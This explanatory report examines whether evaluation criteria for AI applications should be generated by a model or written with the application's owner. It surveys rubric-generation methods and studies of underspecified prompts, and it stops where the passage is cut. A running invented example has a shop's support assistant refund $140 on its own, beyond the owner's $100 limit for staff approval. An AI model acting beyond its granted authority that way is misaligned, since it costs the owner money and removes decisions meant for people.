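# Should evaluation criteria for AI applications be generated by a model or written with the application's owner?

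## What are evaluation criteria, and why have a model write them?

An AI application is a product built on a language model for a particular use, with its own instructions, tools and users. Examples include a shop's support chatbot and a program that drafts a doctor's notes from a recorded visit. The developer, the person or team that builds the application, usually takes an existing model and steers it with a prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every user's message. The application's owner is the person responsible for what it should do, often the developer but sometimes a product manager or a domain expert such as a physician.

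To find out whether an application behaves as it should, an evaluator checks its outputs against criteria. A criterion is one checkable statement about what an output should or should not do, e.g. "the reply states when the refund will arrive". A rubric is a set of criteria, often weighted, used together to score an output. The term comes from education, where teachers mark essays against rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), requires that the criteria be written in plain language and have an explicit structure, that each can be judged without the others, and that different graders can repeat the check.

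Generated criteria are those a language model writes without the owner's involvement. Co-written criteria are those the owner drafts, corrects or approves together with the evaluators, with or without a model's help.

### From criteria to a score

In an invented example, a developer gives a shop's support assistant a tool for issuing refunds. The assistant's entire prompt is an instruction to help customers with their orders and refunds and to be friendly and concise. A model that reads this prompt might write three criteria: the reply deals correctly with the customer's request, it is friendly, and it is concise.

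A person could grade every reply against these, but few teams can do that each time they change the application. Most of the grading is therefore done by an LLM judge, a language model that applies criteria to outputs and returns verdicts or scores. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software that does this in a typical way. The software sends the judge the output and one criterion at a time, because judges that weigh several qualities at once tend to conflate them. The judge answers that the output meets the criterion, that it does not, or that it cannot tell, and cites its evidence in a sentence or two. The software then combines the verdicts. Some criteria don't need a judge. *RubricHub* (2026), a collection of automatically generated rubrics, uses simple rules to check things like word count and a model to assess qualities such as tone.

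Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, tested an application that turns recorded medical visits into chart entries, and they combine the verdicts with a weighted average:

S = 100 × (sum of weight × satisfaction) / (sum of weights)

Satisfaction runs from 0, if the output fails a criterion, to 1, if it fully meets it. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a system for generating rubrics, uses only 0 and 1, and gives critical criteria a weight of 5, major ones 3 and minor ones 1. Suppose the shop treats correctness as critical, friendliness as major and brevity as minor. A customer asks where a parcel is, and the assistant answers correctly and warmly but fails on brevity by taking four paragraphs. The score is 100 × (5×1 + 3×1 + 1×0) / (5 + 3 + 1), or about 89.

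Judges make mistakes in applying criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch had one decide whether students' chemistry answers met the criteria on a marking sheet. It matched the human graders on 78% of 819 decisions, and on 81% after seeing five graded examples. Judges can still be consistent, though. When Shah and colleagues scored the same notes repeatedly against clinicians' rubrics, they typically got the same score each time. Neither result measures whether the criteria were the right ones, and a judge may be unable to notice that one is missing. In *Rubricon*, the judge sees only the output and a single criterion, not the task's prompt, so a requirement that has no criterion cannot affect the score.

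### A reply that passes and fails

The owner of the support assistant wants two more things that aren't in the prompt. Staff should handle any refund above $100, and the assistant should offer a replacement before money. Both are part of the developer intent, the behaviour the developer wants from the application, whether or not it is written down.

A customer writes that a $140 coffee grinder arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The assistant apologises, refunds the $140 immediately and says the money will arrive within five days. The reply is three short sentences long.

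| Criterion | Who supplied it | Weight | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals correctly with the customer's request | Model, from the prompt | 5 | 1 |
| Is friendly | Model, from the prompt | 3 | 1 |
| Is concise | Model, from the prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Passes refunds above $100 to a person | Owner | 5 | 0 |
| Offers a replacement before a refund | Owner | 3 | 0 |

The reply scores 100 on the model's three criteria but only about 53 (100 × 9/17) on all five. Even 53 is arguably too high, since the assistant paid out money it had no authority to pay, and a warm tone should not make up for that.

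Evaluators can avoid this weakness of averages in several ways. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents write software documentation, weights all criteria equally but caps the score of any output that fails a critical one. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide Hamel Husain compiled from questions that came up while he and Shreya Shankar taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, advises against complicated weighted scores and favours counting the share of outputs that pass every check. The grinder reply would fail under that approach, but only if the owner's two criteria were on the list, because no way of adding up the first three would have caught the problem.

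Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a similar example, in which a support assistant handles a frustrated customer's refund. An LLM judge checks that the assistant showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and based its reply on the policy it had looked up. Ordinary code checks that it verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than 100. A model could write the empathy and clarity checks for almost any support desk, but the limit of 100 has to come from someone who knows the business, or from a document where such a person has recorded it.

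### Why evaluators generate criteria

If the owner knows things the model does not, leaving the owner out needs a reason. The reasons mostly concern scale.

Each application needs its own criteria. Public benchmarks compare general-purpose models on shared tasks, so a good result is weak evidence about how well one company's product works. hamel.dev's guide gives the example of an agent that cancels orders. Its developers can't learn from a high score on graduate-level science questions whether the agent picks the right order, or whether it waits for the cancellation to go through before telling the customer. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) similarly distinguishes the tests that the company runs on its models from "contextual evals", which fit one product or internal workflow. OpenAI's own teams have built dozens of contextual evals. Sometimes even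 a single rubric per application isn't specific enough. Shah and colleagues used separate rubrics for each of 823 cases because what belongs in a clinical note depends on the patient.

Few people can write such rubrics. For HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. Chen and colleagues call the cost of this approach prohibitive and give it as the direct reason for automating the work. An expert's first draft is also not always good enough. In Shah and colleagues' study, each clinician picked the best and the worst of several notes on the same visit and then wrote a rubric. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the judge, over three runs, never scored the worst note as high as the best one. Of the 5,797 rubrics the project produced, 3,060 passed.

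The problem is harder for an outside evaluator, who may cover hundreds of applications without ever meeting the people who built them. *Do No Harm?* (2026) studied how often medical chatbots in OpenAI's public store give false information or are open to abuse. It found 6,233 medical chatbots and tested 1,500, because testing them all would have taken more than a year at the platform's limit of roughly 100 prompts every three hours. Even for that sample, agreeing criteria with each developer could have meant hundreds of conversations with people who had no obligation to reply.

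In *LaQual*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) let a model write the criteria instead. Their system scores applications in such stores, the largest of which held more than 3 million at the time, using the information the store displays. A model condenses each application's description into a short label, then writes three quality measures for that label, each with a scoring scale. For both legal and travel applications, the rank correlation between the system's scores and the ratings of 28 people was about 0.6, where 1 means perfect agreement.

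That is respectable for a system that never contacts a developer, but the 28 people rated the applications on the measures the model had written. Their agreement supports the scoring but doesn't test the choice of measures. The system also loses detail at the first step, where all 18 applications that came up in a search for "lawyer" received the same label, "law consulting analysis". Because the measures follow from the label, an assistant whose developer wanted it to turn away criminal cases would face the same measures as one that was supposed to take them.

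### The dispute

Supporters of generated criteria can accept all this and still argue that the criteria are good enough and that no other method scales. Their best evidence comes from the medical study by Shah and colleagues. In its later rounds, rankings of the same notes by a generated rubric and a clinician's rubric agreed about as closely as rankings by two clinicians' rubrics, and the generated rubric cost roughly a thousandth as much. If two qualified people differ that much, it is hard to call a model's departure from either of them an error. Models may also include useful criteria that people leave out. In *DoGBench*, generated rubrics tended to contain more criteria than those written by a project's maintainers, the people who look after its code, and many of the extra criteria pointed to real improvements.

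However, *DoGBench* reports that the maintainers may consider the additional criteria less important, and that human reviewers ranked the non-critical criteria differently depending on the project's customs, with some giving weight to style and others giving it little. A model can therefore write a sensible criterion but give it more or less weight than the owner would.

This is close to the main claim of the opposing view, which is that generated criteria miss the nuance of a particular deployment and that the owner should help write them. Much of the support for this view comes from practitioners' advice, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Anthropic warns that teams lose weeks on features that work in early testing and then fail "unstated expectations", and considers the people closest to the product's requirements and users best placed to define success. OpenAI advises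 against leaving technical teams to judge alone what serves customers, and wants domain experts to share ownership of the definition. According to hamel.dev's guide, ready-made measures such as helpfulness or coherence "create false confidence". That criticism is about scores that are the same for every product, so it applies to generated criteria only to the extent that they are also generic, as the shop's three were.

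The two camps are closer than they sound, because hardly anyone proposes removing people altogether. Tkachenko and colleagues, whose system needs no human labels, still call expert-written rubrics the gold standard and recommend that experts always review what the system produces. Shah and colleagues want to use generated rubrics alongside the clinicians' own, which they keep as the baseline.

But an expert is not necessarily an owner. A physician who reviews a generated rubric can catch medical errors. A customer-service manager from another company, however experienced, could approve all three of the shop's criteria and never learn of the $100 limit. Studies that compare models with domain experts therefore test a slightly different question from the one in dispute, which is whether a model can write the criteria without the person who decided how this particular application should behave.

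Owners can contribute without sitting down with an evaluator by writing an application specification, a document that states what one application must, may and must not do. The owner writes it once, and a model can then generate criteria from it for any number of test cases. For the shop, two added sentences would have been enough to catch the grinder refund. It is less clear whether a specification can replace a conversation between the owner and the evaluator because, as Anthropic points out, two engineers can read the same specification and interpret edge cases differently. For example, if a customer returns a $95 grinder and also wants the $10 postage back, "Pass refunds above $100 to a person" leaves unclear whether the postage counts toward the limit.

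## How does a model write criteria for an application?

Methods for generating criteria differ mainly in what the model reads. In the simplest, it reads a single instruction. In others, it also reads example answers, rubrics from earlier tasks or documents the developer wrote. The model nearly always returns a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, which researchers often call a checklist.

Most of these methods are meant for single requests, such as "write a haiku about autumn", but an application's prompt governs every conversation. An evaluator can run a method once on that prompt and apply the same criteria to every reply, or run it again for each test conversation and include the customer's message. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) combines ten published pipelines in one software library and similarly sorts methods by whether they write a checklist for one input or for a whole dataset. Criteria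 for a single conversation can be more specific, e.g. "the reply deals with the cracked grinder", but the shop's $100 refund limit isn't in the customer's message either.

### Generating criteria from the instruction

The simplest example is TICK, a method from 2024 in which the model reads the instruction and writes yes-or-no questions in one step. An output's score is the share of questions that the judge answers with yes. Zhou and Tan tested their version on 100 pairs of answers from a benchmark that labels one answer in each pair as better. The answer labeled better scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10, and the same in 15. Reading the instruction is therefore often enough to work out what makes an answer good in general.

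The table below shows what direct generation might return for the shop's prompt, which asks for friendly, concise help with orders and refunds. The first six criteria are illustrative, not from a real run. The last two come from an imagined design document, where a team records how a product should work.

| Criterion | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. Answers the order or refund question the customer asked | Stated in the prompt |
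| 2. After issuing a refund, says when the money will arrive | Inferred from the prompt |
| 3. Does not ask for details the customer has already given | Inferred from the prompt |
| 4. Is friendly and acknowledges the customer's problem | Stated in the prompt |
| 5. Is concise (at most four sentences) | Stated, but the number is the model's guess |
| 6. Keeps to the customer's orders and refunds | Inferred from the prompt |
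| 7. Passes refunds above $100 to a member of staff | **Added by the design document** |
| 8. Offers a replacement before a refund | **Added by the design document** |

The model has done a reasonable job with one sentence of instructions. For example, the prompt doesn't mention telling customers when their money will arrive, but a careful reader could infer that they would want to know. Still, the $140 grinder refund passes all six generated checks and fails the other two.

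RocketEval gives the model more to read. In Zhou and Tan's version, the model writes its checklist from the instruction and a reference answer, which is an example of a good response. *RocketEval* (Wei et al., 2025) then has small, cheap models answer the checklist questions and adjusts the weight of each question so that the scores fit existing annotations. A reference answer can reflect some of the owner's intent. If the shop supplied a reply in which the assistant passed a $140 refund to a colleague, the model might write a criterion about passing refunds to a colleague, but it would have to guess the threshold. A reference answer from another model that had read the same prompt would give it no information about the shop's policy.

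OpenRubrics also uses example answers, but only to train the model that writes the rubrics. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, collected prompts that each had two or more answers, ranked from better to worse. The training data took shape in three steps:

1. A model read a prompt with its ranked answers and wrote criteria that explained the ranking. Some were hard rules, which the prompt states explicitly, and others were principles, which are unstated qualities such as sound reasoning.
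2. The same model used the new rubric to choose between the answers. The researchers discarded cases where it chose the wrong one.
3. They trained a smaller model on the prompts and the surviving rubrics.

The trained model reads only a prompt and returns a rubric. The rubric can reflect preferences that no prompt states, but only those in the model's training data. For the scientific and medical questions in that data, even the rankings came from other models. A shop's unstated preference for offering replacements first would be missing from the rubric unless it were common in the training data.

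### Starting from qualities that people choose

People play a small part in CheckEval by first naming the qualities that matter, such as coherence and fluency for a summary. The model then breaks each quality into narrower questions, adds variations and filters the result, according to *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025). CheckEval produces one checklist for the whole dataset, which suits an application better than a new list for every message.

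Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several of these methods on the same tasks in *RubricBench*. RocketEval produced an average of 4.4 criteria per task, TICK 6.3, CheckEval 14.6 and a version of OpenRubrics 15.4, while most of the human rubrics had four to six. CheckEval's lists covered the largest share of the human criteria, and Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because people chose its starting points.

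If the shop's owner chose the starting points, one might be "refund authority". The model could turn this into the question "Does the assistant stay within its authority to issue refunds?" That is closer to the owner's concern than anything in the first six rows of the table. But a judge couldn't answer it without knowing the refund limit, so someone would still have to ask the owner what it is.

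It is hard to recommend one of these methods for every application. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that the most useful way to create a checklist varied with the judge and the task. Zhou and Tan saw little difference between two methods when they scored 100 authors' replies to their peer reviewers. Scores from direct generation had a rank correlation of 0.253 with the reviewers' ratings, and starting from chosen dimensions raised this only to 0.267. Their library also includes methods that learn from people's comments or recorded evaluation sessions, but these methods need more of people's time.

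### Reusing criteria from earlier tasks

An evaluator who has human-written rubrics for other tasks can show them to the model. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) searches a collection of past requests for those closest in meaning to the new one. For medical conversations, the model reads the new conversation along with 20 similar ones and the rubrics that physicians wrote for them. It then writes criteria with positive points for good behaviour and negative points for harmful behaviour.

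The examples can show the model how experts think about a type of problem. Dhole and Agichtein found that examples brought generated rubrics closer to the physicians' own, but Tkachenko and colleagues saw no improvement when they added expert rubrics from other tasks in the same dataset to their system, Rubricon. They suggest that requirements may differ too much between tasks, even within one dataset, and that their detailed instructions may already have covered most of what the examples could add.

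Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026), in *From Cases to Criteria*, illustrate the difficulty of reusing criteria from similar requests with a request for a hotel room that costs at most $300 for two nights, including taxes and fees. The most similar past request asks for a family hotel at up to $300 *per night*. A model that copies that request's rubric would check the wrong limit and ignore the fees. A more useful criterion is in the rubric for a restaurant booking, which requires the total to include a mandatory service charge. Although the topics differ, both tasks require the price to include every charge.

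The RubricDuo system is designed to find such requirements. Before a new request arrives, a model reads past requests and their rubrics and labels what each criterion checks. It groups labels with the same meaning under a shared concept, such as "budget compliance", and links each concept to the original criteria and requests. When a new request arrives, the model drafts a rubric using the request, similar past cases and the relevant concepts. It then revises each criterion after reading past criteria that share its concept, including ones from unrelated topics.

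The second step, revising the draft, helped more than the elaborate index. It raised the judge's accuracy in picking the answer that people preferred by about three percentage points. Replacing the index's links between concepts with an ordinary search by meaning and keywords lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, less than the usual variation between runs.

Either system could help with the shop's assistant if the collection held rubrics for other shops. A rule that another shop's staff must approve refunds above $250 would suggest that refund limits matter, but it would also give the model the wrong limit for this shop, and an evaluator who didn't know the shop might not notice.

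### Drafting, testing and pruning

The methods so far write a rubric and at most revise its wording. In Rubricon, Tkachenko and colleagues also test each criterion on real answers. Rubricon first collects five answers from a stronger model and three from a weaker one. The model that writes the rubric reads the task, the stronger model's answers and any reference material from experts, then drafts five separate rubrics. A judge checks all eight answers against every criterion.

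Rubricon then calculates what Tkachenko and colleagues call the strong–weak edge of each criterion *c*:

e(c) = (pass rate among the stronger model's answers) − (pass rate among the weaker model's answers)

If four of the five stronger answers pass and one of the three weaker answers does, the edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. A criterion that every answer passes has an edge of zero, because it doesn't help to tell them apart. A negative edge suggests that the criterion rewards the wrong thing. Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average edge and adds to it in four steps:

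- **Gap fill.** The model takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts.
- **Prompt coverage.** It splits the task into separate requirements and writes criteria for any that the rubric lacks.
- **Negative probing.** It writes deliberately bad answers that the rubric might fail to penalise. A reviewer, also a model, reads only the task and one of these answers and lists its defects, which become new criteria.
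- **Completeness probing.** It writes an answer intended to satisfy every criterion. A reviewer lists what is still missing, and this too becomes new criteria.

Finally, Rubricon prunes the rubric by deleting any criterion with an edge below −0.10 and any that a model flags as one a weak or evasive answer could satisfy. The adding and pruning can then start again on the shorter rubric, and the main experiments ran both steps twice.

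One worked example shows why pruning matters. A user writes that a friend has eaten peanuts, has a swollen throat and is struggling to breathe, and asks whether to "just take over the counter meds". The first rubric ranked the test answers much as a physician's rubric did, with a rank correlation of 0.613. The correlation fell to 0.420 after the model added criteria, then rose to 0.925 after Rubricon deleted several checks. One of these was a check against reassuring the user that the friend could stay at home, which an evasive answer could pass without giving any useful advice. The researchers chose to display this single case, and the average effect was much smaller.

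#### Why pooling the drafts did worse

A simpler method is to keep everything in all five drafts. Tkachenko and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks by comparing how the same answers ranked under generated and expert rubrics.

| Rubric | Average criteria per task | Average rank correlation with expert rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| The selected draft | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| All five drafts pooled | 103.2 | 0.402 |
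| After two rounds of adding and pruning | 32.3 | 0.428 |

Pooling was better than using one draft but worse on average than refinement, although the two were nearly equal on the benchmark of everyday consumer tasks. Pooling also gave the judge about three times as many criteria to check.

Tkachenko and colleagues conclude that broader coverage is not enough without targeted additions and pruning, and their step-by-step results from the first round support this. Pooling in criteria from the rejected drafts didn't improve the correlation, which went from 0.364 to 0.362. The two kinds of probing then raised it to 0.395, and pruning raised it to 0.408. Much of the gain therefore came from finding faults that the drafts had missed and deleting bad criteria, rather than from pooling.

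Duplicates may be another reason, since the researchers left them in the pooled rubric. Suppose all five drafts for the support assistant include a friendliness criterion with a weight of 3, but only one includes a criterion for finding the right order, with a weight of 5. In the pooled rubric, friendliness has a total weight of 15 and finding the right order has 5. The experiment doesn't show how much this mattered. Removing duplicates is also difficult. When the researchers asked models to do it, a broad filter flagged distinct criteria as duplicates, and a cautious one missed real duplicates.

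Unnecessary criteria can do similar damage even when they are all different. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose correct answer is Canberra, scored with one criterion for correctness and two for style. A wrong answer in the right style meets two of the three criteria and outscores a correct answer that meets only the correctness criterion.

To avoid this, their system starts with an empty rubric and tests each new criterion before adding it. A model reads the question and the current rubric and proposes a criterion. It writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits the answer so that it no longer does. The edited answer may be worse because the criterion is useful, or only because the edit damaged a good answer. So the model also writes the best answer it can while ignoring the criterion, then edits that answer to meet it. The system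 keeps the criterion only if the version that meets it is better in both pairs.

These tests remove criteria that make no difference to quality, but another model determines what counts as quality, so they could remove a criterion the owner wants. Suppose the stronger model issues every refund itself, while the weaker one often fails to use the refund tool and passes customers to staff. The weaker model would then follow the shop's rule about large refunds more often, giving the rule a negative edge, and Rubricon would delete it even if the owner had supplied it.

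### Reading the developer's own work

Developers also show what they want through the material they produce while building an application. SPADE, a 2024 system by Shreya Shankar and colleagues, uses successive versions of a prompt to generate checks for the application's outputs. The edits can be more informative than the final text. A developer who adds "never promise a delivery date" has probably seen the assistant promise one, so that instruction is worth testing. The history is less useful for the shop, because a prompt that has always been one sentence has no edits to learn from.

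#### PROMPTEVALS: developers' prompts, a model's criteria

*PROMPTEVALS* is a dataset of 2,087 prompts and 12,623 criteria, or about six per prompt. In the abstract, Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *PROMPTEVALS*, describe the data as "sourced from developers". This is true of the prompts, which developers had shared in a public collection run by the software company LangChain. The criteria came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in three passes:

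1. The model read a prompt and a list of the kinds of constraint that developers place on outputs, such as length, format and tone. It returned a first set of criteria.
2. It read the prompt again and added explicit requirements that it had missed.
3. It deleted criteria that were incorrect, redundant, irrelevant or hard to check.

Developers influenced the criteria indirectly, through an earlier study that interviewed 51 of them and produced the list of constraints. The researchers checked the results themselves. They introduced the second pass after finding that the first missed an average of 1.35 criteria per prompt. When they reviewed the final lists for 200 prompts, they added an average of fewer than 0.02 criteria per list and removed fewer than 0.2.

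That is strong evidence that the lists match the prompts, but much weaker evidence that they match what the developers wanted, because the researchers were working from the same text as the model. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for no more than five highlights from a financial table. They accept a criterion on the number of highlights, and one against repetition because a reader can trace it back to the prompt. They reject a check on grammar and spelling as not specific to the task. By this standard, the shop's $100 limit would probably count as an error, since nothing in the prompt supports it. Vir and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may miss some of the developers' intentions, and say that ideally each developer would help write the criteria.

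Vir and colleagues also trained two small open models on the dataset to write criteria from a prompt in a single pass. The small models' criteria scored about 0.82 for similarity in meaning to the dataset's criteria, against 0.68 for GPT-4o working in one pass. The small models had learned to reproduce in one pass what GPT-4o writes in three, which is useful if speed matters. Here too, the scores don't show that either small model is better than GPT-4o at identifying what a developer wants.

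#### POLICY-TREE-GEN: design documents

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) describes POLICY-TREE-GEN, a system that reads a product's requirements and technical design documents as well as the prompts in its source code. A model picks out sentences that set security rules or restrict the use of data, and sorts them into acceptable inputs, unacceptable inputs, acceptable outputs and unacceptable outputs. A second model checks each rule, and the system attaches relevant examples from the documents.

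The model returns a structured list of rules, called a policy tree, with links to their sources. For a human resources application, one rule allowed the assistant to use only resolved cases from a particular portal. Another required the system to flag any help article containing details that identify an employee. A model could not guess either rule from an instruction to help with HR questions. A further step turns the rules into prompts for models that screen the application's inputs and outputs. Security engineers can approve these prompts, reject them or ask for changes.

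The system still missed many rules. Kholkar and Ahuja compared its results with policies that security engineers had written for two internal applications. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the engineers' rules for the HR application and 19.4% for the security operations application. No other model found more than 18% for either. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The researchers also measured how closely the extracted text matched the engineers' wording, which suggests that the engineers' rules came from the same documents. If so, many of the rules the model missed were in the documents it was given.

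A design document would therefore help the shop only if it contained the refund policy and the model extracted it. POLICY-TREE-GEN might well extract the $100 limit, which restricts what the assistant may do without a person. It would be more likely to miss the instruction to offer a replacement first, because that is a customer service preference and the system looks for security rules.

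## How much of a developer's intent is in the prompt?

Suppose a second shop gives its support assistant the same one-sentence prompt as the shop with the $100 refund limit. Its owner would rather lose some money than keep a customer waiting, and so wants the assistant to refund any damaged item immediately. A model that generates criteria from the prompt can base its rubric only on that text and its general knowledge, which are the same for both shops. The wording might change from one run to the next, but the changes won't depend on which shop the rubric is for.

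At least one shop therefore gets the wrong rubric. A criterion that requires staff approval for refunds above $100 would be wrong for the second shop, and one that rewards immediate refunds would be wrong for the first. A rubric that left the subject out would give the $140 grinder refund the same score in both shops, even though one owner would fail it and the other would pass it. A vague criterion such as "follows the shop's refund policy" would leave the judge unable to decide.

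The argument also applies to the criteria's weights. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get to a campus. One answer names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in at most 12 words. Each answer meets two of the rubric's four criteria. If the first answer's criteria weigh 0.35 each and the second's weigh 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and swapping the weights reverses the result. Two developers could therefore agree on all four criteria and still need different rubrics because they would weight the criteria differently.

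### Missing information and missed inference

A generated rubric can lack a criterion the owner wants for two reasons. One is missing information, which is intent that appears nowhere in the material the model received, like the $100 limit. The other is a missed inference, which is a requirement that a careful reader could have derived from the material but the model did not. An example would be a model that read the shop's prompt but wrote no criterion about telling customers when their money will arrive.

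The distinction matters because a better model can fix only missed inferences. Pan and colleagues told LLM judges which of two answers was better on each of five criteria, and instructed them to name a winner only if it was worse on no criterion and better on at least one. Six open models without step-by-step reasoning often broke this rule, naming a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 cases where each answer was better on at least one criterion. In a separate test, models with reasoning switched on did so in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't reveal which of two conflicting criteria an owner cares about more. When the researchers gave OpenAI's recent model GPT-6.1-sol full answers and a rubric with no rule for trade-offs, it failed to state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

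The two kinds of gap can be hard to tell apart in practice. *TestJack* (2026), a system for auditing coding benchmarks, treats an unstated requirement as inferable if most models implement it without being told. This test is sensible, but it can be wrong in both directions. Models may misread a task in the same way, or they may recognise a requirement and skip it because nothing rewards the extra work.

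### The limit on guessing

Many of the wishes developers leave unstated are so common that a model's guess is nearly always right. For example, hardly any shop wants its assistant to be rude. But where developers want different things, there is a limit to how often any model can guess correctly.

Suppose 70% of the developers who might write a given prompt want one behaviour on an unstated point, and the other 30% want the opposite. The best a model can do is always choose the majority's preference, which is right for 70% of developers. Knowing more about developers in general can't raise that figure, because the model has no way to tell which group this one belongs to. If there are *n* independent points like this, and a share *p* of developers is in the majority on each, then:

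P(every guess is right) = pⁿ

For five points at 70%, this is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

| Share of developers in the majority on each point | 1 point | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

An evaluator who checked the guesses one at a time would think the model did much better than one who checked whole rubrics. At 70% accuracy per guess, the model gets an average of 3.5 points out of five right, but about five in six developers get a rubric with at least one wrong guess. The five-in-six figure assumes the points are independent. If the same 30% of developers were in the minority every time, the model would get all five right for 70% of developers.

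People can prefer different answers to the same prompt, and *Diverging Preferences* (2024) lists underspecified requests among the reasons. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), Peng, Bigham and Wu asked 20 people to choose between the same 600 pairs of app screens. A model had generated both screens in each pair from one description. Any two people picked the same screen 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. People's choices matched the majority's in 66.9% of cases when their preference was weak and 77.7% when it was strong, which works out at about 70% overall.

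Carelessness might explain some of that disagreement, but probably not most of it. When 13 of the participants reconsidered their choices on the 106 most contested pairs, they kept 92.7% of them. The bigger limitation is that app screens are largely a matter of taste, and the participants didn't own the apps. Agreement also varied by type of screen, from 72% for forms down to 54–57% for media players and a few others. We shouldn't expect exactly 70% for refund limits, and some points will divide developers far less.

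### How often models meet unstated requirements

How much a prompt's omissions matter depends on how many of the developer's unstated wishes are easy to guess. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied this by leaving requirements out of prompts and checking whether models met them anyway. It defines underspecification as omitting essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible.

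The researchers chose three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. Each task had 20 requirements, such as mentioning visa rules or warning about bad weather. Every prompt stated only ten of them, and the researchers varied which ten so that each requirement appeared in half of the prompts. They ran the prompts on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4o and o3-mini. Small programs or an LLM judge checked the outputs, and a person who reviewed 1,095 of these checks agreed with 95.6% of them.

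Yang and colleagues counted an unstated requirement as guessed if at least 98% of outputs met it. By this strict standard, the models guessed 41.1% of them, but the rate depended heavily on the type of requirement.

| Type of requirement | Share guessed when unstated |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
| Applies only under some condition | 22.9% |
| About format | 70.7% |
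| About content | 39.9% |
| About style | 32.0% |

The low figure for conditional requirements is a problem for the shop, because both of its unwritten rules are conditional. One applies only to refunds above $100, and the other only when a replacement is possible. Unwritten format requirements are easier for models to meet, probably because model makers have already trained them to follow widely shared conventions.

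Behaviour that the model has to guess is also less stable. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3, and found that performance on 5.9% of the requirements left out of the prompt fell by more than 20% after an update, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. After one minor update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to write product descriptions that readers could skim. If a developer had never needed to ask for that, the prompt wouldn't have mentioned it, and a rubric generated from the prompt might have had no criterion for it.

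The main results also held on two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, although the models guessed only 25.1% of the unstated requirements there. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer reasoning model, showed the same pattern. All these models are now old, and current ones may well guess more of the requirements.

#### Why developers leave things out

Adding requirements to a prompt can make models follow each one less reliably. When Yang and colleagues put 19 requirements in a prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them on average, and Llama met 79.7%. When a prompt contained only one requirement, the two models met it 98.7% of the time on average. They then built an optimiser that chose which requirements to state. It improved accuracy by 3.8% on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40%, partly by dropping instructions that the model already followed by default.

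Criteria generated from a prompt may miss some of the developer's requirements, because developers write prompts to steer a model rather than to record everything the application should do. These purposes can conflict, so a carefully tuned prompt may be a worse record of the developer's intent than a clumsy one. The requirements it leaves out are also the most likely to fail after an update, when the developer most needs criteria to catch the failures.

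Developers also leave out requirements because they haven't noticed that they need them. Many start with a short prompt and add instructions as they see things go wrong. Yang and colleagues calculate how many outputs someone must read to have a 95% chance of discovering an unstated requirement this way:

N = log(1 − 0.95) / log(1 − r × v × d)

Here *r* is the share of requests where the requirement applies, *v* is the share of those requests where the model violates it, and *d* is the chance that the reader notices a violation. If a fifth of the shop's conversations involved a large refund, the assistant mishandled half of those, and the owner noticed every mistake, the owner would need to read about 29 conversations. If only 2% of conversations involved a large refund, the owner would need to read about 300.

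#### What the results mean for criteria

These experiments measured how models behave, not what criteria they write, and a model may be better at writing criteria. It might omit a weather warning when advising a traveller, but include weather warnings when asked to list what good travel advice should contain. Studies that compare generated rubrics with human ones, such as RubricBench, test criteria more directly.

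The way Yang and colleagues assembled their requirements is some evidence in favour of generation. GPT-4o proposed 39 of the 60 requirements (65%), 14 by predicting what might go wrong and 25 by criticising the outputs of smaller models. The other 21 came from existing prompts. Three annotators for each task then picked the requirements they thought important, and each of GPT-4o's 39 was picked by at least one. When prompts left out the requirements that came from criticising outputs, models met them only 21.5% of the time. So a model can often propose a requirement that people care about, even when models rarely meet it unless the prompt states it.

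However, the same procedure made it nearly impossible for a requirement like the $100 limit to appear on the list. The researchers discarded requirements that were too specific, and the annotators chose from a list instead of describing an application of their own. Nearly every requirement on the list was one a model could think of or a published prompt already contained. So the study is good evidence about requirements that many developers might share, but it can't show how many of a particular developer's wishes are missing from the prompt.

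### Removing constraints on purpose

Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, instead started with complete instructions. For each of 49 problems from HumanEval+, a public collection of short Python programming tasks, they wrote a full description, then deleted constraints such as the order of the results or what to do in a special case. They turned every deleted constraint into a hidden test. The model saw only the shortened description, and one further test checked the part of the task that remained.

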